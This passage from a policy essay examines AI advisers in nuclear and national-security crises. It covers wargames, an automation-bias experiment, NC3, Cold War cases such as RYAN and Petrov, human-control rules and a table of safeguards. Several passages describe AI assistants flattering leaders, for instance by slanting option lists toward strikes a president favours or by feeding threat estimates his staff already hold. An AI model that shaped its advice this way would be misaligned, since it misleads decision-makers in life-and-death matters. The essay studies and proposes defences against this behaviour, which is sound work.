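None of this involved a person acting on the advice. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés played through an Arctic crisis against an AI adversary, but the aim was to see whether the adversary was believable (National Security Institute, *Playing the Adversary*, 2026). The CIA has tried using AI as an adviser. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the agency ran in April 2025 with In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with the intelligence agencies. Six people, each with an AI assistant, worked on a response to a geopolitical scenario.

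The players picked their assistants by temperament. The choices included a "Pacifist", which preferred the least aggressive course, and an "Aggressor", which preferred the most aggressive. A player who asked the Aggressor for military options got a detailed list. The players used their assistants often and were generally receptive to the advice. Four of the six players answered a survey, and three of them said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered.

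Brennan and colleagues see considerable value in letting people choose the kind of advice they get. This seems a mistake for a national leader, at least if he can choose only one assistant. A president who wants to strike and picks the Aggressor will get encouragement that looks like analysis. It would be better to give the Pacifist and the Aggressor the same reports and let him see where they disagree.

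### When people trust the machine too much

Advice can mislead a leader or officer even when it doesn't flatter him. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A small experiment for an undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a computer's missile warning to be false in 1983.

The participants worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the assessment put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended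 a pre-emptive strike.

Of the 35 people whose AI had been reliable until then, 11 (31.4%) launched, compared with 3 of the 34 (8.8%) who had no AI. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In a third group, whose AI had given an obviously excessive warning in one of the earlier crises, only 9.1% launched.

About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. Officers might check more carefully, or they might trust a system more after it had been right for years. No group received the same warning from a person, so some of the effect may be ordinary trust in a confident adviser. There doesn't seem to be a stronger published test with officers or officials who do this kind of work.

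The third group's result is still encouraging because it suggests a cheap form of training. An agency could have its officers watch an assistant fail on a past case before they rely on it. The same exercise might work for sycophancy if each officer saw the assistant agree with one of her own views that turned out to be wrong.

### The missing experiment

To test whether an agreeable assistant is dangerous in a crisis, researchers would have to keep the intelligence the same, vary the leader's stated view and rank, and measure the change in both the advice and the decision. No published experiment seems to do this. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) comes closest, with a business experiment in which a model advised on a vice-president's investment plan. When he wanted to put more money into an earlier choice, the model supported him in only 28 of 1,000 cases, and never when that choice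 had gone badly. So a model doesn't always agree with a senior person. But this is a textbook mistake that probably appears many times in the model's training data, and the experiment didn't vary the vice-president's rank.

In a crisis version, officers could read a set of invented cases, including the one about forty thousand troops at the border. Each officer would estimate the chance of an attack and say which response she favoured. She would then get advice from either an AI assistant or a small human staff, both working from the same forty reports, and give a final estimate and decision.

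Researchers can randomly decide whether an adviser is told an officer's opinion, even though they can't randomly assign the opinion itself. They could also vary whether the adviser believes the opinion comes from the president or a junior officer. Given the doubts about Payne's ladder, the response options should include concessions and allow a free-form answer. Some cases should have a short deadline, and others should introduce a credible new report halfway through to check whether the advice still follows the evidence.

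The main results for each kind of adviser would be how far the advice moves towards the officer's opinion when the adviser knows it, and how much closer her final estimate stays to that opinion as a result. Suppose the figures are 20 and 5 points for the AI, and 12 and 9 points for the human staff. The AI would flatter more, but the staff would do more harm, because officers discounted the AI's flattery and believed their colleagues'. This is plausible because the members of the public in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment seemed to correct for an ordinary chatbot's agreement.

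Fifty officers judging ten cases each could be enough for the experiment, if their judgments were close to independent. If their final estimates vary by about 20 points, roughly 250 judgments with the opinion disclosed and 250 without it would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. The British trial of competing hypotheses also had 50 analysts. Finding out whether the AI and the human staff differ by 5 points would take about 200 officers, plus the staffs to advise them. Researchers have assembled larger numbers of civilians. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) uses data from 365 groups in which several people advised a leader who made the final decision.

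The human side of the comparison would be the hardest to get right. A volunteer playing a staff officer has nothing to fear from a volunteer playing the president, so he will probably be franker than a real officer. This would make the AI look worse than it should. Using real commanders and their own staffs would reduce the problem, provided the staffs believed their commander would read what they wrote.

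## Nuclear decisions and the shortage of time

A president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons might have weeks to question his advisers, or less than ten minutes. Nearly every safeguard against people or an AI assistant telling a president what he wants to hear takes time, so in the fastest crises only those prepared beforehand are left.

### What NC3 does, and where AI could fit

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people and systems that warn of an attack, advise leaders and carry their orders. The American network has about 250 systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Infrared satellites detect missile launches, and radars track the missiles as they approach. Another system combines these data to assess whether an attack is under way. Because the satellites and radars work on different physical principles,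 the same fault is unlikely to cause errors in both. Secure links let the president confer with his advisers, and hardened satellites and relay aircraft carry his orders to bombers, submarines and missile silos.

AI could help to detect an attack, to judge what an adversary intends, or to set out the president's options. Detection has a right answer, since a missile is either in the air or it isn't. Detection software can be disastrously wrong, but flattery is unlikely to be the reason, because the software works from sensor readings that don't depend on what the president hopes to hear. Militaries have automated parts of this job for decades. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based programs that identify launches and pass them to human operators for checking. It also describes Pathfinder, a newer system that combines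 data from more than 300 sensors for the command that defends North American airspace.

Suppose the state with forty thousand troops at its neighbour's border also has nuclear weapons, and satellites photograph its missile launchers leaving their garrison. No sensor can show whether the state intends to fire them, protect them from attack or frighten someone. A language model would have to infer this from reports, speeches and the wording of the question, any of which may reveal the answer the president expects. A list of options is just as easy to slant. An assistant that has read that the president wants to look firm could offer three kinds of strike and one weak diplomatic note. Nobody could call the list false, because every option on it might be feasible.

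At a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), 30 specialists made a similar distinction. They saw little risk in using AI for maintenance or for combining warning data, and more risk in using it for planning, targeting and advice on decisions, where there is less reliable data to check the output against. Public sources don't show whether any country uses language models within NC3.

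A model could influence a nuclear decision without being part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, worries about analysts who use a language model for an ordinary assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning. He points out that leaders may not know AI was involved, and wants them to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments behind nuclear options. A sycophantic answer would probably reach a president by this indirect route, because it requires no change to NC3 and nobody has to approve it.

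### Ten minutes or thirteen days

The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. He may ask his military commanders for advice, but neither they nor Congress can overrule him. Officers may, however, question an order they think is illegal. An aide who stays near the president carries a case that reportedly contains prepared war plans. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Detecting the attack and transmitting an order would take up part of that time, and some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and choose.

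Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, warns that hypersonic gliders, new weapons that steer around sensors, could cut the total time for verifying an attack and weighing a response from 15–30 minutes to under 10.

The president doesn't have to decide before the missiles land. Submarines at sea would probably survive, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that no rule requires him to launch on warning. Critics of the prompt-launch option cite several Cold War false alarms and fear that a president who can launch quickly may do so by mistake. Its defenders reply that he would be unlikely to treat an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Whether he would wait depends partly on what his advisers have told him about the adversary in the preceding weeks.

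Most nuclear crises would give him longer than that. On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that American aircraft had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and the crisis lasted thirteen days. On the first day he and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing the sites, but by the 20th he had chosen a naval blockade. Singer notes that many of the most dangerous ideas came up in those early days and were dropped after further discussion.

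During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers had time for several of the safeguards that intelligence agencies still use. The agencies completed two formal estimates, on 19 and 20 October, of how Moscow would react to various American moves. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that his advisers would speak freely, which is much like keeping the user's opinion out of a prompt. On 27 October he doubted that negotiation would get the missiles out. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told Kennedy that he disagreed. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for American concessions.

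A slanted judgment of an adversary's intentions can do harm long after it is written, because it changes how a president interprets an alarm. Suppose satellites would detect 99% of real attacks and give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, then by Bayes' rule an alarm should raise it to only about 1%. But suppose the president fears the adversary, and an agreeable AI assistant has spent the past month helping his staff write that the daily chance is 1 in 1,000. Starting from that estimate, the same alarm would raise the chance to about 50%.

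A second, independent radar could correct this if it also detects 99% of attacks and rarely gives false alarms. If it should have seen the missiles and hasn't, the chance of an attack falls back to about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show why an adviser who exaggerates a threat during a quiet month can be dangerous later, when leaders have only ten minutes to decide. They also show how valuable it can be to wait for the second radar.

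### RYAN, or reporting what Moscow feared

Leaders sometimes want to hear that their fears are justified. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He announced RYAN, a joint programme with Soviet military intelligence to detect a surprise attack. The name came from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

Moscow gave its officers stationed abroad a list of signs of a coming attack. In London, these included lit windows and parked cars at government buildings after hours, and changes in the price that hospitals paid blood donors, even though British donors weren't paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming. But Moscow had ordered them to report signs of one, so they did. Moscow took the reports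 as evidence and asked for more.

Much of this account depends on Gordievsky, who defected in 1985 and had reason to make his story dramatic. But he copied many of the KGB's instructions, which he and the historian Christopher Andrew published, and East German files confirm that the programme existed. If he described his colleagues correctly, RYAN fits Betts's definition of politicisation, because the leaders' view determined the reports. Officers could produce such reports without lying, by mentioning a lit window and leaving out that they thought it meant nothing.

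The list was also badly designed. It is reasonable to watch for an increase in blood supplies, as it was in the border case, but only if somebody knows how often such increases happen in peacetime. Officers who report only lit windows can't provide that comparison.

A KGB computer program seemed to support the same fear. According to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the program compared Soviet and American power using about 40,000 weighted items. By 1984 it put Soviet power at 45% of America's, well below the roughly 60% that its users considered safe. People had chosen the items and weights, so the precise result could simply reproduce their assumptions.

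### How dangerous was Able Archer?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence followed it closely. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought it might be cover for a real attack.

The advisory board's review makes the strongest official case that the danger was real. It found that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert and that some had prepared nuclear weapons for their aircraft. Gordievsky reported that Moscow had wrongly told its stations abroad that American bases were on alert. The board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It praised Leonard Perroots, an American general in Europe, for not raising his own forces' alert in response, though it thought he had acted on incomplete information.

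By contrast, an American intelligence estimate of May 1984 judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In a 2020 article, the historian Simon Miles used Soviet-bloc archives to argue that the bloc's intelligence services knew Able Archer was a regular exercise, and that RYAN was hardly working yet. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, one of the most senior Soviet officers at the time, later said he did not remember the exercise.

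The evidence for a military alert is much stronger than the evidence that anyone in the Kremlin expected war that week, and armies often take precautions against things they think unlikely. The two sides agree about RYAN itself more than they seem to. Even if the exercise never came close to causing a war, a programme that collected only alarming signs would have been a terrible source of advice in a crisis that did come close.

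On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Relations with the United States were dreadful because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard that month. The warning matched what Petrov's government feared, but he reported a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently set off the warning.

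Petrov later explained that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also admitted that he hadn't been sure. The popular claim that he saved the world may be too strong, because he could not have launched anything himself and some specialists doubt that his superiors would have acted on the satellite warning alone. But unlike Gordievsky's colleagues, he put his doubt in the report.

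His reasons also show how preparation can help. He had an idea of what a real attack would look like before the alarm sounded, and he had a second kind of sensor to check the alarm against. Neither would have helped in a small attack before the radar could detect the missiles.

### Three views of AI advice

Many specialists worry that AI will reinforce what leaders already believe. The most direct evidence comes from a workshop that the European Leadership Network, a group of current and former officials and experts, described in February 2026. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports that groups played through a simulated nuclear crisis three times. In the first round, they had only ordinary intelligence and diplomacy. The organisers added deepfakes, cyber disruption and AI-generated misinformation in the second round, and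 AI warnings about where bias might enter a decision in the third.

Participants tended to take the AI's output as confirmation when it matched their group's expectations, and were more likely to put it aside when it contradicted them. They also described, from their own work experience, staff who tell leaders what they think the leaders want to hear. If real leaders behave the same way as the participants, removing sycophancy from the model would solve only part of the problem, because leaders would still ignore honest answers they disliked.

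The workshop provides weak evidence at best. The organisers had asked participants to look for bias, every group played the rounds in the same order, and the report contains participants' reflections but no measurements of their decisions. None of the participants was a head of government.

McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, thinks the danger is greatest where one person dominates the state. Such leaders choose loyal advisers over competent ones, and the advisers may fear for their lives if they object. She adds that AI can magnify the human biases it learns from, but her evidence concerns sexist and other offensive content, which has little bearing on nuclear advice. Her account of the advisers is more persuasive. Staff who are too frightened to disagree with a leader are also unlikely to install an AI system that would contradict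 him.

*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI advice may push leaders towards force by speeding up decisions and making uncertain situations look certain. The argument is mainly theoretical, and its real-world comparisons come from targeting in Gaza and Ukraine. But in a simulated Taiwan crisis hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations.

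A more hopeful view is that AI could widen the choices a leader considers. The political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that a machine's lack of emotion could help leaders see a crisis from the adversary's side and find opportunities for restraint. Pogrebna and Paul's participants also thought AI could expose hidden assumptions and suggest alternatives, as some players in the CIA's advisory game said their assistants had done. An assistant could have listed a blockade as an option on the first day of the Cuban crisis, but it's less clear that it could have replaced Thompson, whose opinion counted because he knew Khrushchev and was willing to contradict the president to his face.

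Singer thinks the discussion is misplaced, because leaders won't consult AI on nuclear decisions. He argues that politicians trust their own judgment too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives or to follow a machine's advice when they disagree with it, and that voters would be appalled if they tried. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

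Singer is probably right that no leader will let a machine overrule him. But sycophantic advice supports what a leader already thinks, so his self-confidence doesn't protect him from it. It can also reach him without his consulting a machine, if his staff used one to write his brief. Singer's list of dangers includes misperception and overconfident people, and agreeable advice would make both worse.

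### The rules cover who decides

Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions.

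Several international statements make similar promises. Britain, France and the United States committed to human control in a 2022 UN paper. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) said it was unclear whether either country had done anything to put the agreement into practice.

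In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). He was speaking of military decisions in general. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work.

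The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It calls for human control and oversight of these systems until countries eliminate nuclear weapons, though Assembly resolutions don't bind governments. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents in the committee vote included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

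The result is strange because three of those countries had already promised human control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to a "global governance regime". The vote may therefore reflect opposition to international regulation more than opposition to the principle. The text also put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

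Another agreement may be possible. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, but Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments might find it easier to cooperate on AI and nuclear weapons together than on either alone.

All these rules concern who makes the decision. A president who personally orders a strike after reading a flattering assessment has complied with all of them. The word "informing" in the 2022 American policy comes closest to covering advice, but an officer who passes on a slanted summary still counts as a human in the loop. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no American guidance for judging proposals to use AI in NC3. Such guidance could require Shanahan's disclosure and the results of a paired-prompt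 test, so that readers know an AI assistant helped and how easily the user's opinion changes its answers.

### Safeguards for weeks, hours and minutes

The table lists what advisers could do in each period and what they would need to have ready. Its entries are judgments about what is practical, because nobody has tested these methods against one another under nuclear time limits.

| Safeguard | Weeks | Hours | Minutes | Needed beforehand |
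|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing hypotheses | Analysts build and dispute a full matrix | A model updates an existing matrix and specialists check the decisive ratings | The briefer names the main innocent explanations | Hypotheses and what each predicts |
| Red team or critic | A rival team writes its own assessment | One person or model attacks the draft | The briefer reads out a prepared objection | Objections and the evidence that would defeat each |
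| Stated probabilities | Staff forecast small events and score the results | Staff give numbers and the assistant's past record | The briefer gives the sensors' false-alarm rate | Scores and records of past alarms |
| Dissent | Agencies write dissents into a joint paper | Each agency gives its view by telephone | Officers on the call state their doubts | A rule that the briefer must ask for doubts |
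| Paired prompts | Testers use questions from the crisis itself | Testers check the most important question | None | Tests after every change of model |

When the staff have weeks, they can use almost every safeguard. One exception is the State Department's Dissent Channel, where replies take weeks. A reply to a message about the Cuban missile crisis would have arrived only after the crisis had ended. If the launchers at the border leave their garrison on a Monday, rival agencies can write separate assessments by Thursday. The staff can record the assistant's answer before the president gives his view. They can also forecast whether fuel trucks will follow the launchers by the weekend, then check whose forecast was right.

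In a long crisis, an AI model can produce a new assessment every few minutes, and a president who gets forty a day can keep reading until he finds one he likes. It would be better to update the assessment at fixed times and explain each change.

When a decision is due within hours, the number of people who can check the work limits how much gets checked. If checking one rating takes five minutes, three specialists could check about 70 of the 280 ratings in the ACH matrix for the border question in two hours. They should start with the ratings that would reverse the conclusion if changed. They also need the hypotheses in advance, because a tired group that already expects an attack may not think of an exercise, a bluff or an attempt to protect the missiles.

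When only minutes remain, a president can't usefully question an AI assistant about the adversary's intentions. He has no time to check its answer, and his question would probably show the assistant what he fears. Software should still help to combine the sensor data, but any text about intentions should come from analysis that people debated and finished earlier. That text would have to be very short. If the president has ten minutes and the briefing takes two, an officer speaking at 150 words a minute can say only 300 words.

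Those words might include the number of missiles, whether both kinds of sensor agree, and how many false alarms the system has produced. They should include the best prepared objection, such as that a surprise attack would normally involve far more missiles, and the reply that a small first strike could aim to destroy the command system. They should also cover what he would lose by waiting, because he may never have considered that his submarines would still be there in an hour.

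Preparation can reinforce the official view in a crisis as easily as challenge it. RYAN's warning signs were agreed in peacetime, and they made its reports worse. A better list would include signs that an attack is unlikely, and record how often each sign appears in an ordinary month. Agencies that disagree about the adversary should write the list together, and someone should revise it after every large exercise, since Able Archer included procedures that Soviet observers hadn't seen before. Staff should also practice using the list, including in scenarios where the alarming conclusion is wrong.

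Governments can also create more time. At the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, participants discussed hopes that AI would give leaders more time to decide, but pointed out that changes in doctrine could do this too, and that faster analysis might instead push leaders to decide sooner. A president who decides in peacetime not to launch on a warning alone would have hours rather than minutes to make the decision. Supporters of prompt launch would object that this weakens deterrence. But the policy would let his advisers use far more of these safeguards, and it would not depend on any model being honest.
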